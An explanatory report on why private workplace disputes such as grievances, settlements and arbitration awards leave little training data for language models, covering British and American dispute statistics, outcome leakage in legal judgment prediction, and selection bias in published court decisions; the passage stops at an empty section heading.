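# Missing training data from private disputes, and what it does to AI judgement

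## What are private disputes, and why is so little of them available to train AI?

A dispute is private when the parties, or the body that decided it, keep its outcome and reasons from the public. Some private disputes end in arbitration, where the parties submit to a private decision-maker's binding decision, called an award. Many more end in a settlement, an agreement that closes the matter without anyone deciding who was right. Many workplace disputes end even earlier, with an internal HR ruling, which is the employer's own decision on a grievance, complaint or disciplinary charge. The remaining disputes go to court, and only some of those produce an opinion the public can read.

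Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text, so what they learn about how conflicts end depends on which conflicts leave a written record and who can access it. Workplace disputes are a good first example because Britain and the United States both count them at several stages between the first complaint and the courtroom.

### One complaint and its possible ends

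Suppose a warehouse supervisor in Leeds believes a manager passed her over for promotion because she had taken time off for an illness. She may complain to a colleague, perhaps have an awkward talk with the manager, and decide that a fight isn't worth it. Apart from a stray message or two, no record of the dispute would exist.

If she files a formal grievance, the resulting file will contain her letter, interview notes, the promotion scores and a decision letter. British employers have to explain the outcome to the employee, including the evidence they considered and their reasoning, as the employment adviser Rebecca Hughes points out in *Weaponising AI*. Both the employer and the supervisor therefore have a written copy of the reasons. Data protection law helps keep the file closed. The file contains personal data about everyone involved, and her medical details have extra protection, so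 the employer needs a lawful basis for any new use of the file and should not keep it longer than necessary. Legal privilege, the right to withhold confidential communications with a lawyer, covers any legal advice the company took. The company also doesn't particularly want to publicise the dispute.

She may instead settle. The record is then a short contract containing a sum of money, perhaps an agreed reference, and very often a confidentiality clause, commonly known as a non-disclosure agreement. If she talks, the employer can sue for breach. Separate rules protect the negotiations. English courts generally refuse to hear evidence of settlement offers, and a tribunal cannot hear what someone told a state conciliator unless that person consents. These rules of evidence do not ban publication, but they keep the negotiations out of the court file, which might later have become public.

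Arbitration is rare in British employment disputes, but if the supervisor had worked in Ohio, she might well have signed an arbitration clause on her first day, before any dispute arose. The parties, the arbitrator and the institution that administered the case would then hold the award. The contract or the institution's rules may require that it stay confidential. The rules of the London Court of International Arbitration, for instance, commit the parties to confidentiality as a general principle. Boris Praštalo (2024) writes in *Arbitration Tech Toolbox* that most awards stay confidential, and for that reason doubts that anyone could assemble enough of them to train an AI arbitrator. The number of American workers affected is less certain. In *Arbitration is failing California employees*, Genie Harrison (2019) cited a projection by two advocacy groups that by 2024 almost 83% of private-sector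 employees without a union would be taking complaints "behind closed doors". Since that forecast, Congress has let workers who allege sexual harassment or assault choose court instead.

The last way a dispute can end is in a judgment. In Britain the supervisor's case would go to an employment tribunal, which usually sits in public and publishes its judgments on an online register. But the judge may give reasons aloud at the end of the hearing and put them in writing only if a party or an appeal court asks. Without written reasons, the register may show little more than whether the claim succeeded. American juries give no reasons. Very few complaints end in a full published opinion with facts, arguments and a reasoned result, which is what people tend to picture when they think of "the law".

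### How many disputes leave at each stage

Most of the numbers for Great Britain come from Acas, the Advisory, Conciliation and Arbitration Service, a public body that tries to settle workplace disputes before they reach a tribunal. Acas (2025) surveyed 4,558 people of working age in August and September 2025 and found that 44% had experienced conflict at work in the previous year. Of those, 45% had talked to their own manager about it, 30% had talked informally to the other person, and 19% had done nothing. Nine per cent had used a formal grievance or complaint, and another 9% had left the organisation (people could give several answers). Under 0.5% had filed a tribunal claim.

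Those percentages give 440 people with a conflict per thousand workers, about 40 formal grievances and at most two tribunal claims. The count of conflicts is very broad because Acas included difficult relationships and rows with customers, many of which no court would hear. The tribunal figure is rough because it rests on fewer than ten respondents, under 0.5% of the 1,943 people in conflict.

The administrative records are firmer. A British worker who wants to bring a claim must in most cases notify Acas first, and Acas dealt with more than 150,000 such notifications in 2025–26, 27% more than the year before. Its quarterly bulletin, *Early conciliation and employment tribunal data for England, Scotland, and Wales*, tracks what happens to them. Workers sent in 36,151 notifications between October and December 2025, counting each group case once, and 24,699 of them (68%) had not led to a tribunal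 claim by the time of publication. Acas had arranged settlements in 3,624 of those 24,699 disputes. For the other 21,000 or so, well over half of all notifications, the bulletin records only that no claim had been made. Some workers will have given up, some will have settled privately, and a few may have made a claim later.

Of the claims that did reach a tribunal and ended between January and March 2026, 80% ended without a hearing. Acas settled 69% of those and the workers withdrew the rest. If 32% of notifications become claims and 20% of claims get a hearing, then

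0.32 × 0.20 = 0.064,

or about six notifications in a hundred. The two percentages describe different groups of cases, so the product is only an estimate, but it lands close to the 7% in Acas' *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) for closed cases that ended in a hearing.

Discrimination complaints are more likely than wage complaints to become tribunal claims, but those claims are much more likely to end before a judge rules. Simple disputes over money, such as unpaid wages, were the least likely to become claims. Some 79% never did, compared with 64% of the most complex disputes, those involving discrimination or whistleblowing. Among the disputes that reached the tribunal, 63% of the money claims ended without a hearing, compared with 85% of the complex ones.

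Even simple totals can be missing for disputes that reach a tribunal. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), the official bulletin, reports a backlog of 70,000 single claims at the end of June 2026, but the courts service has suspended the annual tables on compensation and on who had a lawyer while it merges two case systems.

The American figures are similar. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles discrimination complaints, received 88,201 new charges in fiscal 2025 and filed 94 discrimination lawsuits, according to the EEOC's *FY 2027 Agency Performance Plan and FY 2025 Agency Performance Report* (2026). That is about one suit for every 940 charges, though this ratio exaggerates how few charges reach court because it leaves out suits that workers file themselves. Outside the federal workforce, the agency recovered $528 million for workers through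 mediation, conciliation and settlement before any lawsuit, and about $27 million through litigation.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) begins conciliation only after finding reasonable cause to believe that discrimination occurred, so these are not weak cases. But Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids the agency and its staff to publish what happens in conciliation without the written consent of those concerned. The EEOC's own list of successes names two employers that paid over vaccine mandates, UT-Battelle and Mercyhealth. It also includes a "confidential conciliation agreement" worth over $1.74 million, with the employer's name left out.

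### Unwritten, closed and unreasoned

People who speak of missing dispute data tend to run together three different situations.

Some disputes are *unwritten*. The fifth of people in conflict who did nothing left no document, and neither did most of those who sorted things out by talking. This is probably the largest group by far, and it includes a good deal of successful conflict resolution, since half of the people in the Acas survey said their conflict was largely or fully resolved. Neither legal changes nor engineering can make these disputes available for training, because there is no text to release.

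Others are *closed*, meaning that someone wrote down what happened and why, but the file is kept in an HR system, a law firm or an arbitral institution. Typical examples are grievance decision letters and reasoned awards. These records could in principle be used to train a model if their owners agreed and the law allowed it.

The rest are *unreasoned*, meaning that a record exists but doesn't explain the result. In the EEOC's sexual harassment case against SkyWest Airlines, the jury awarded more than $2 million, which a statutory cap reduced to $300,000. Anyone can look up both numbers, but not which testimony persuaded the jurors. Arbitration awards can be unreasoned too. The UNCITRAL Model Law, a United Nations template that many countries have adopted for their arbitration statutes, requires an award to state its reasons unless the parties agree otherwise, as Praštalo notes. A settlement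 is usually both closed and unreasoned, so lifting every confidentiality clause would mostly reveal sums and standard terms. Even the sum doesn't show whether an employer was at fault, since it may pay £10,000 because it was in the wrong or because a hearing would cost £15,000.

### Where dispute records would enter a model's training

Developers train a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, much of it from the public web. It gets most of its general knowledge from this stage. In *fine-tuning*, developers train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, typically requests paired with good responses. In *preference training*, people, or other models standing in for them, compare or score responses, and developers train the model to produce more responses like the higher-rated ones. This last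 stage has a large influence on how the model weighs competing considerations and what tone it takes.

Dispute records could be used at each of these points. Published judgments and forum posts about bad bosses are the kind of text already used in pretraining. They serve as public proxies, meaning published material that a model learns from in place of private disputes. Closed files would be most useful in fine-tuning, where a developer could pair the evidence in a grievance with the decision letter that followed. Preference training would ideally have experienced conciliators or arbitrators choose the better of two proposed outcomes, but their judgement comes largely from cases they are not allowed to discuss. Records that give no reasons have a narrower use. A few thousand settlement sums might teach a model to predict what cases settle for, but would teach it little about what the sums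 should be.

*Ready, Willing, and Able* (Bareham, Atkinson and Marshall, 2025) identifies access to legal data as one of two critical challenges for legal AI in Britain, alongside skills and awareness.

### Who already uses AI in these disputes

People use AI in private disputes despite the shortage of training data. Employees are the most visible users, because their employers notice when they draft grievances with chatbots. WorkNest's *Seven in ten employers report rise in AI-assisted grievances* reports a survey of more than 900 HR and business professionals, in which 70% had seen an increase and 37% a significant one. Irwin Mitchell's *Lawyers Say AI-driven Complaints Raise Unrealistic Hopes, Deepening Workplace Divides* (2025) reports a poll of 200 HR professionals, 60% of whom suspected AI in at least one grievance. Scottish Legal News' *AI-assisted complaints fuel workplace disputes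 as new employment laws loom* reported in December 2026 on a survey of 501 British employers by the consulting firm Gallagher. Among the employers that had seen a rise in bullying, harassment or discrimination disputes, 33% blamed AI-written complaints.

These numbers may be unreliable because WorkNest, Irwin Mitchell and Gallagher all sell services to employers with workplace problems, and all three asked employers for their impressions. Employers can mistake a long letter full of statutory references for a chatbot's work when a union representative wrote it.

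Tribunal judges have better evidence, since they can count filings. Interim relief is an emergency order that keeps a dismissed worker in the job, or at least on the payroll, until the full hearing. *Judges warn that AI-generated claims for interim relief are clogging up* (2026), from the barristers' chambers 42BR, reports that applications have risen from about 20 a year nationally to about 20 a month in each regional office. With ten offices, that would make 2,400 a year, a 120-fold rise, which is consistent with the "more than hundred-fold" increase reported in Irish Legal News' *Britain: AI leading to increase in complexity of employment claims*. Few explanations other than AI could account for a jump that large in such an obscure procedure. The evidence linking AI to the general growth in claims is weaker, and the judges said only that AI was "likely" behind the greater complexity they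 were seeing.

Outside Britain, the evidence is more testimony than measurement. In the United States, Rebecca Foxwell advises workplace investigators to adapt to a growing number of AI-drafted employee complaints (*Understanding Risks Of Employees' AI-Drafted Complaints*). An employment lawyer told The Irish Times that AI tools could be contributing to a rise in complaints in Ireland (*AI tools make it 'quicker and easier' to submit worker grievance claims*, 2026).

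The evidence on AI use by those who decide disputes is less complete. Hughes advises employers who handle grievances not to use AI for their replies, which suggests that some are tempted to. Acas plans further "risk-managed experiments" with AI tools in its services, and the EEOC is exploring AI tools for the staff who answer public inquiries. The American Arbitration Association has gone furthest, with an AI Arbitrator that drafts awards for a human to review. The employer surveys do not cover insurers or private mediators, so they don't show how common AI is in claims departments or mediators' offices.

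Workers who would once have dropped a complaint without writing it down may now use a chatbot to produce four pages, so a dispute that would have left no written record now leaves a private one. It is doubtful whether those pages would make good training material. WorkNest describes AI-assisted grievances as longer and more detailed, whereas the International Bar Association's *Strategies for managing the use of AI in employee disputes* reports legally styled documents with little or no factual detail. The company that runs the chatbot also has a copy of the exchange, and may train on it if its terms and the user's settings permit. But that copy contains only one side's account, from before anyone had investigated. The employer sends its answer to the worker by letter, so the AI company doesn't learn how the case ended unless the worker returns to the chatbot and types it in.

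## What do models learn from instead?

Companies that sell language models rarely publish a full list of their training text, so the clearest view of what is available comes from collections that researchers assemble openly. *Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the largest for law, with about 256 gigabytes of English text from 35 sources, mostly American and all already public. The collection includes court opinions, briefs, statutes, contracts, congressional hearings and the letters of the American founders. None of the sources described is a collection of arbitral awards or internal HR rulings. A few awards have probably got in as exhibits to court filings, since a party asking a court to enforce or overturn an award has to show it to the judge.

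A model therefore has to learn about private disputes mostly from public proxies. What it can learn depends on who wrote those proxies and why.

### Text by judges and arbitrators

Court opinions are the largest source in the Pile of Law, with more than three million documents. Judges write them to explain and justify a ruling to the parties and to any court that might hear an appeal, so they concentrate on the facts that bear on the ruling. They generally leave out what the parties offered each other beforehand, what either would have accepted, and whether they could go on working together. The collection also has over a million court filings, in which lawyers argue one side and seldom include evidence that neither party chose to cite. Courts and agencies withhold some material as too private, such as sealed cases, juvenile criminal records and applications for asylum or disability benefits.

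The mix of cases depends on what institutions publish, which is a poor guide to what people quarrel about. The Pile of Law has about 26 decisions on veterans' benefits for every decision of the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that rules on disputes between employers and unions. In each veterans' case, a veteran asks for more and the government defends the status quo.

British judgments are largely absent, because BAILII, a free online repository of them, forbids users to store copies. In *Researching Legal AI*, Sargeant and Steffek (2024) describe their Cambridge Law Corpus, which gives academics access to more than 320,000 decisions from 53 courts and tribunals, the oldest from the sixteenth century. Applicants need a research plan and ethical approval from their university. A company would have to gather the judgments itself from public sites, subject to each site's terms.

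About 19,000 of the corpus's decisions come from the Employment Tribunal. They are closer to ordinary working life than appeal court decisions, since they deal with unpaid holiday, botched redundancies and bad managers, and the judge often has to decide who said what. But most claims settle or lapse before a judge writes a decision.

Researchers who build tests from judgments narrow the selection further. *NitiBench+* (2026), a Thai benchmark of legal questions, kept decisions in which the court applied at least three substantive provisions and dropped procedural rulings and purely factual disputes. That makes sense for a test of legal reasoning, but it would exclude a grievance over whether a manager made a certain remark, which is almost entirely a dispute about facts.

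Some arbitration awards are published. In unionised American workplaces, arbitrators decide grievances under the collective agreement, and commercial publishers print a selection of the awards. The profession's code of conduct forbids arbitrators to make an award public without the parties' consent, so the printed awards are those that the parties agreed to release and an editor chose. Awards in disputes between foreign investors and governments are easier to find. ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre for such disputes, also needs both sides' consent to publish, but since 2022 it has treated silence as consent. Investment tribunals write at great length for states and a small circle of specialist lawyers, on subjects such as cancelled mining licences and electricity tariffs. A model can learn from their awards how arbitrators reason, but it will learn very little about what a warehouse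 supervisor in Leeds should expect from a grievance panel.

### Text by the parties and their advisers

Models can learn the worker's side of a dispute from forums. Henderson and colleagues wanted questions and answers in plain English, so they included r/legaladvice in their dataset. In this section of the website Reddit, people describe a legal problem and strangers answer. To reduce the risk of teaching a model bad law, they removed posts containing profanity and kept only those with at least one answer that had more than eight net upvotes. However, upvotes measure what readers found convincing, which may not be legally correct.

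Someone who posts there wants help or sympathy and tells one side of the story. The employer doesn't reply, nobody attaches the promotion scores, and the thread may well stop before the dispute does. (How models themselves rule on such stories has become a research topic of its own.)

HR manuals and law firm articles mostly give the employer's side. Employers and their consultants write manuals so that managers will follow the same steps each time, and so that a tribunal will later accept that the procedure was fair. A manager can learn from a manual to interview witnesses, keep notes and offer an appeal, but not how past grievances turned out. Law firms write articles to attract clients, and mostly discuss published judgments, which are themselves only a proxy for private disputes. It is not publicly known how much of this text any commercial model was trained on.

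Some material resembles private files but comes from public records. *LexPilot* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, contains 864 conversations in which a client gradually reveals the facts to a lawyer, much as a real client would. Its developers generated the conversations from civil judgments on China Judgments Online, a public database of court decisions, and two legal experts wrote sample dialogues and corrected the results. Every simulated client is therefore based on a case that ended in a judgment.

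*Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes part of its test from statutes and old exam papers. One item asks for the exact wording of an article on what a worker can do when an employer breaks a mediation agreement, and a model could answer it perfectly without having seen one.

### How a case description gives away the result

Judgments have a further defect, which matters most when a model is meant to predict how a dispute will end. Judges write up the facts after deciding the case, so their wording can give away the result. This is called outcome leakage. For example, if the account says that the worker failed to produce any evidence of the alleged remark, a model can predict who won without using any employment law.

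In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) measured how much such wording helps, using 33,158 claims from 13,253 Employment Tribunal judgments. For each claim, the models received a description of a few words, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts, typically about 80 words long. A language model had written the summaries for an earlier project, under instructions to leave out the outcome. The models had to label each claim as a win for the worker, a loss, or "other", such as an order for more evidence. The language model DeepSeek v3.1 supplied the labels for the 32,030 training claims, and a human expert with access to the full judgments labelled the 1,128 test claims.

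The researchers scored the models by a measure called Macro-F1. Take the label "win". *Precision* is the share of the model's "win" predictions that were right, and *recall* is the share of actual wins that the model found. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score is low if either precision or recall is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so the rare label "other" counts as much as "loss". Losses make up 49% of the corpus, so a model that always answered "loss" would be right about half the time. Its macro-F1 would be only 0.22, because its F1 would be 0.66 for losses and zero for wins and for "other".

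The best model, a simple linear classifier that adds up weights for 5,000 three-word phrases, scored 0.623. DeepSeek, given only a prompt, scored 0.47 without examples and 0.54 with five. Two law PhD students who specialised in employment law read the same summaries and scored about 0.51.

This is weak evidence that machines predict better than lawyers, because the students' instructions estimated a minute and a half per claim, while the classifier had 32,030 labelled claims from which to learn how often each kind succeeds. Sargeant and Steffek report that in an earlier study of the same tribunal, human experts scored about 19% higher than the best model, a fine-tuned language model called T5. The experts and models in that study predicted the outcome of whole cases, with "claimant partly wins" as an extra category. Sargeant and Steffek also warn that the study's summaries may leak information.

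Watson and colleagues looked for wording in the claims that revealed the outcome. At least one of the two students flagged such wording in 289 of the 1,128 test claims, about a quarter, and all but one of the standard classifiers did better on those claims than on the rest. The exception processed only single words, so it could not use a phrase like "was unfairly dismissed". The researchers then had DeepSeek pick out any of the 5,000 phrases that plausibly disclosed a result. It picked 200, including "claimant failed to" and "respondents failed to".

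A classifier that used only those 200 phrases scored 0.561, better than the students. Deleting the phrases from the test claims lowered the original model's score from 0.623 to 0.609, so it had been relying on them somewhat. But a new model trained without the phrases scored 0.616 by using other information in the summaries that was almost as useful.

How reassuring that is depends on the list of 200, which is rough. A law professor and a PhD candidate each checked a sample of 30 phrases and agreed on 73% of them. The professor agreed with DeepSeek on only 53%, even though the question was yes-or-no. The list could contain errors in both directions. One of the giveaway phrases, "unauthorised deduction from", also appears in the ordinary name of a type of wage claim, so some of the 0.561 may come from knowing the type of claim. Any leaks that DeepSeek missed still contribute to the retrained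 model's 0.616. The experiment gives good reason to think that usable signal remains once the crudest giveaways are gone, but it can't establish that this signal is free of hindsight.

The models in the comparison are also some way behind current ones. DeepSeek v3.1 was the only large language model, and it was not fine-tuned for the task. *NitiBench+* used two much stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, to prepare its questions. A stronger model might score higher because it understands more employment law, but it might also pick up subtler hints or remember the case, since the judgments are public and could have been in its pretraining text.

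### The same cases, described before the decision

Deleting phrases removes only the leaks that somebody recognises. A better test would use descriptions written before the decision, and the European Court of Human Rights publishes some. For a minority of complaints, the court sends the government concerned a summary of the facts as the applicant tells them, with questions to answer. This often happens years before the judgment.

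Medvedeva, Üstün and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, trained three types of model on these early documents and, separately, on the facts sections of the final judgments in the same cases. Each model predicted whether the court would find a violation of human rights. The ranges below give the lowest and highest Macro-F1 among the three models for each year of test cases.

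| Year of judgment | Facts taken from the judgment | Document from before the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.75–0.82 | 0.58–0.66 |
| 2017 | 0.78–0.84 | 0.64–0.66 |
| 2018 | 0.78–0.86 | 0.64–0.67 |
| 2019 | 0.79–0.92 | 0.60–0.65 |
| 2020 | 0.56–0.62 | 0.57–0.61 |

From 2016 to 2019, every model scored between 0.11 and 0.30 higher on the judgment text. The exception was 2020, when scores on the judgments fell sharply. Medvedeva and colleagues checked the length of the cases, their vocabulary and the countries involved, but could not explain the drop.

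Leakage probably explains only part of the gap. The early document contains only the applicant's story, whereas the judgment also reflects the government's answer and the court's own investigation. A model with less information would do worse even if no judge had slanted the facts. Length doesn't seem to matter, because the simplest model did about as well after the researchers cut the judgment facts down to the length of the early documents.

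On the 2019 judgments, a neural network pretrained on large amounts of text scored 0.92, and a simple classifier based on short phrases scored 0.79. On the early documents for the same cases, they scored 0.64 and 0.65. The pretrained network did better only when it was given an account written after the decision. Both models are tiny by today's standards, so current models might not score so similarly on the early documents, but a big improvement on judgment text is weak evidence of better prediction.

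Medvedeva and colleagues proposed keeping the word *forecasting* for predictions from text that existed before the decision, and calling the rest *classification*. A later survey by Medvedeva and Pauline McBride found that only 12 of 171 papers on predicting court decisions actually did forecasting. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) repeats this count in arguing against overoptimism about legal AI. Newer work still uses text that did not exist before the decision. The dataset behind *JPO* (2026), a method for predicting criminal judgments, takes both the facts and the outcome of each case from the same published document, though with some controls for leakage.

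Branting and colleagues' study of misconduct complaints against American lawyers, summarised by Medvedeva and colleagues, may be the closest this literature comes to HR files. The study tested six systems on predicting whether the bar association would investigate a complaint or close it. Using the complaint alone, the best system scored 0.52 on a version of F1 that weights each outcome by how common it is. The best score rose to 0.70 only when the systems also had the intake staff's codes for the type of allegation. Much of the useful information seems to have come from an official's first reading of the complaint, and a model advising the person who complained would not have that reading.

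### What it takes to clean a collection of judgments

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about taste in creative work, but an appendix gives an unusually frank account of trying to remove hindsight from a corpus of legal outcomes. The corpus covers twelve areas, including job discrimination, minimum wage and overtime claims, and union disputes. The first version had about 91,000 cases, and a model scored an AUC of 0.818 on it. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guesswork.

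The 0.818 was inflated. The software that extracted the facts had also copied verdicts, awards and back pay. Between 17% and 22% of the opinions in each part of the corpus were written after the result, for instance in arguments over legal fees or a settlement.

The researchers started again from about 1.16 million opinions of the federal trial courts. They told the extraction model to keep only the events that led to the dispute, then had a second model try to name the winner from those facts alone. They rewrote the instructions until the second model reported no real leaks of the outcome. A simple count of words then found more leaks, such as stock phrases about settlements, that gave away the outcome only across thousands of cases.

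The team read cases by hand and found that some court forms in one area contained no facts, and that the extraction model had invented some. It had done this in five of 20 sampled cases from that area. Four of those five had the same outcome, so the invented facts had become a clue to the outcome. The team removed 2,639 cases of this kind.

Filtering out words doesn't remove all the hindsight, because some of it lies in which facts the judge chose and how warmly the judge described them. Spangher and colleagues tested how well a judge's tone alone could predict the result. Where a judge had written up the facts after a trial, tone scored 0.718 in one area of law and 0.656 in another. At an early stage, when the facts still came from the plaintiff's complaint, the scores were 0.573 and 0.538.

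The cleaning also made the cases less typical. The team dropped settlements, since they have no winner to predict. They also dropped people without lawyers, because going to court alone was a strong clue to the outcome. In one area, such people won 3.9% of the time, against 14% for the others. Both choices are reasonable if the aim is to study how judges decide. But a model trained on the result would have no examples of settlements or of people who argue their own case, and both are common in workplace disputes.

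### What a high score means for a live dispute

Suppose a company offers the supervisor in Leeds a tool that scores 0.9 on published tribunal judgments. She can infer that the tool can usually identify the result from a judge's account of a case that went to judgment. That would help someone sorting old judgments, and it is some evidence that the tool has learned real patterns in how tribunals decide.

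She would instead type in her own letter, her memory of some meetings and perhaps the promotion scores. Her employer hasn't answered yet, and no judge has decided whom to believe, which is most of the case in a dispute over facts. The 0.9 doesn't measure how the tool performs on that sort of input, and the results from Strasbourg suggest that it would do worse. A fair test would use the forms that each side files at the start of a tribunal claim, but Watson and colleagues report that researchers mostly cannot get them.

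Even a correct prediction of "loss" might mislead her. Watson and colleagues' labelling rules count both withdrawn and settled claims as losses. A worker who drops her claim in return for £20,000 and a good reference therefore gets the same label as a worker whom the tribunal disbelieved. The labellers had little choice, since the public record of a settled claim often shows only that the worker withdrew it. But most British claimants who get anything get it through a settlement, and a model trained on those labels learns to classify settlements as losses.

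## How do published cases differ from unpublished ones?

Measuring how far published cases mislead requires comparing them with unpublished ones. Outsiders can't do that for most private disputes, but two kinds of archive allow a partial comparison. Courts keep a file on every lawsuit, including those that settled before a judge wrote anything, and the agencies that help appoint labour arbitrators keep unpublished awards. Researchers have used both to look for selection bias, the error that arises when the visible cases are not a random sample of all cases.

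### Discrimination suits in Chicago

Siegelman and Donohue (1990), in *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip*, used a government list of 4,310 employment discrimination suits filed in Chicago's federal court between mid-1972 and the end of 1986. They matched the docket numbers against Lexis, a commercial legal database, and found an opinion for only 867 of the suits, or 20%. This count is generous because it includes suits with an opinion on any point, even one that left the final result open.

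They then drew a random sample of each kind, 114 suits with an opinion and 105 without, and worked through the original paper files.

| | No published opinion | Published opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | 68% | 35% |
| Certified as a class action | 1.9% | 13.1% |
| Outcome appealed | 1.9% | 20.1% |
| Alleged age discrimination | 6.7% | 25.4% |
| Alleged race discrimination | 63.8% | 48.2% |
| Complained of a firing | 75.2% | 62.3% |
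| Average thickness of the file | 2.0 inches | 5.2 inches |
| Mean award per plaintiff | $12,375 | $47,907 |
| Plaintiff's win rate, settlements excluded | 3% (1 of 30) | 13% (9 of 70) |

Only the gap in the last row could plausibly be due to chance. If the two groups had the same true win rate, a gap that large would turn up about 15% of the time.

Someone who read only the opinions would conclude that about a third of these suits settled. Weighting the two samples by their share of all the suits gives a very different answer:

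0.20 × 35% + 0.80 × 68% ≈ 61%

The difference in awards is also large, but it is based on 15 published suits and 18 unpublished ones. Only one plaintiff in the unpublished sample won at trial, so most of those 18 sums were presumably settlement payments that happened to be in the file. If so, even the court's records had no usable figure for most of the 70 settlements.

Whether published cases make workers look more or less successful depends on what counts as success. Among the suits that one side won, plaintiffs did better in the published group. But if a settlement counts as a partial success, 69% of the plaintiffs without a published opinion got something, compared with 43% of those with one. Both figures may be a little high, since plaintiffs may have dropped some of the suits coded as settled. A model trained only on the opinions would probably greatly underestimate a worker's chances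 of getting anything. It might also overestimate her chances before a judge, though the evidence for that is weak.

The published suits were also bigger and more complicated. Two-thirds of them alleged something that went on over time, such as harassment, compared with half of the unpublished suits. Plaintiffs in the published suits asked for more, including changes to the employer's practices. Among plaintiffs whose jobs were known, factory operatives made up 17% of those in published suits and 33% of those in unpublished ones. Complaints about race and about firing, the most common kinds in the files, were less common in the published opinions.

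The share of suits that produced an opinion also varied by location. In samples from seven federal districts, 30% of discrimination suits in New York had produced an opinion on Lexis, compared with under 6% in Dallas, Atlanta and New Orleans. Siegelman and Donohue estimated that New York accounted for 22.4% of civil cases in the seven districts but 38.5% of opinions.

Some scholars who relied on opinions drew doubtful conclusions from them. Paul Burstein studied appeal decisions and concluded that women often acted collectively against discrimination and won more than half their cases. Siegelman and Donohue checked this against a national sample of 1,106 discrimination suits, published and unpublished. Of the 356 that alleged sex discrimination, only 16% had more than one plaintiff, and win rates in discrimination suits generally were closer to 20% than to 50%. Burstein had acknowledged that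 appeals were not a random sample of disputes, but Siegelman and Donohue thought he generalised from them anyway. A model trained on the same appeals could easily overestimate how often women sue together and how often they win.

### What published cases can still show

The Chicago suits are old, and legal databases have grown since. The share of suits with an opinion on Lexis rose from 6% for those filed in 1974 to 27% for those filed in 1986. Even so, in *Mapping the Iceberg* (2020), Boyd, Kim and Schlanger found that the work of the federal trial courts looks different depending on whether researchers use published opinions, the two main databases (Westlaw and Lexis), or the courts' own electronic records.

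Published cases need not mislead about everything, because a sample is biased only with respect to a particular question. Siegelman and Donohue give a simple definition. Let X be whatever one wants to know about a case, and let Z record whether it has a published opinion. The published cases are biased for X when

E(X | Z = published) ≠ E(X),

which means that the average of X among published cases differs from its average among all cases. Suppose X is whether the plaintiff received any money. Settlement takes many of the paying cases out before a judge writes an opinion, so the published average will be off. Now suppose X is how the judge ruled on a motion to end the case, in which one side asks the judge to dispose of a claim without a trial. A suit that settled early has no such ruling, so it has no X to leave out, and bias can enter only through the choice of which rulings go into the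 database.

Siegelman and Donohue cite evidence that trial judges are more likely to publish an opinion when they grant a motion that ends a case than when they deny one. A model trained on published rulings would therefore tend to overestimate how often such motions succeed. It could still learn how judges reason about them, which supports using public rulings as a proxy for private disputes, at least for tools that help lawyers argue motions.

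### Decisions that the databases lack

Some disputes end in a judge's decision that a lawyer, or a developer buying legal text, could not easily find. In the United States, this has been easy to miss partly because of the word "unpublished". Federal appeal courts label almost nine in ten of their decisions "unpublished", meaning that they do not bind later courts. For years scholars assumed that nearly all of these decisions were on Westlaw and Lexis anyway.

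*Missing Decisions* (McAlister, 2021) found that around 27% of the roughly 34,000 decisions that ended federal appeals on their merits in one twelve-month period were missing from the legal databases Westlaw, Lexis and Bloomberg Law. In some years the share was as high as 40%. One decision missing from all three concerned Antonio Jones, a prisoner who alleged that an officer had repeatedly pepper-sprayed him while he sat on the ground in full restraints. The court ruled in 2017 that a jury could decide whether the officer had acted maliciously, which arguably made new law in that part of the country.

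Decisions are missing mostly for administrative reasons. Commercial databases depend largely on what courts post for free, and some courts issue certain decisions in a form that stays behind the paywall of PACER, the federal courts' electronic filing system. The missing decisions appear to come disproportionately from appeals by criminal defendants, noncitizens and people without lawyers. *Missing Decisions and the United States Court of Appeals*, a published response, notes that McAlister counted the missing decisions from summary tables and left out the Federal Circuit, a specialised appeal court. The 27% figure is therefore less certain than the existence of a large gap.

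Immigration appeals are an extreme case. Kagan, Gill and Marouf (2018), in *Invisible Adjudication in the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, used PACER to list appeals against deportation, then searched for the decisions made on substantive grounds. Lexis lacked nearly half of those from the Ninth Circuit, the largest appeal court, and Westlaw had almost none of the missing decisions. Many of the documents on PACER were locked to everyone except the parties, so paying for access would not have solved the problem.

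McAlister (2023) found that decisions in cases where people represent themselves are harder to find and more likely to give little reasoning. A model trained on appeal decisions would therefore have fewer examples of these cases and less explanation in each.

Varsava (2024) found that, with other factors held constant, federal appeal courts were more likely to publish opinions written by men than by women, and by white judges than by Black judges. A developer who kept only binding precedents, perhaps hoping to get the best law, would also affect whose writing the model learned from.

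Britain has similar gaps. *Publication of listed judgments*, a report by ICLR, which produces the main English law reports, tracked judgments that courts in England and Wales had announced in their daily lists. About one in five did not appear on Find Case Law, the official free database. That count doesn't properly cover decisions given aloud on the day, which are easier to lose. *How Public is Public Law* examined 5,408 judgments from 2015 to 2020 by the Administrative Court, which hears challenges to government decisions. All were available from a commercial service, but only 55% were on the free site BAILII. The Law Gazette reported that the gap was biggest for oral judgments, because the courts had no system for obtaining the transcripts.

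Judgments in ordinary disputes are even harder to find. The National Archives' *Courts and coverage* says that Find Case Law doesn't routinely receive judgments from the County Courts, which decide most everyday claims about debts, housing and broken contracts. Money and better administration could fix much of this, since the parties were never promised secrecy, but confidential awards and settlements are a harder problem.

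### Two publishers, opposite errors

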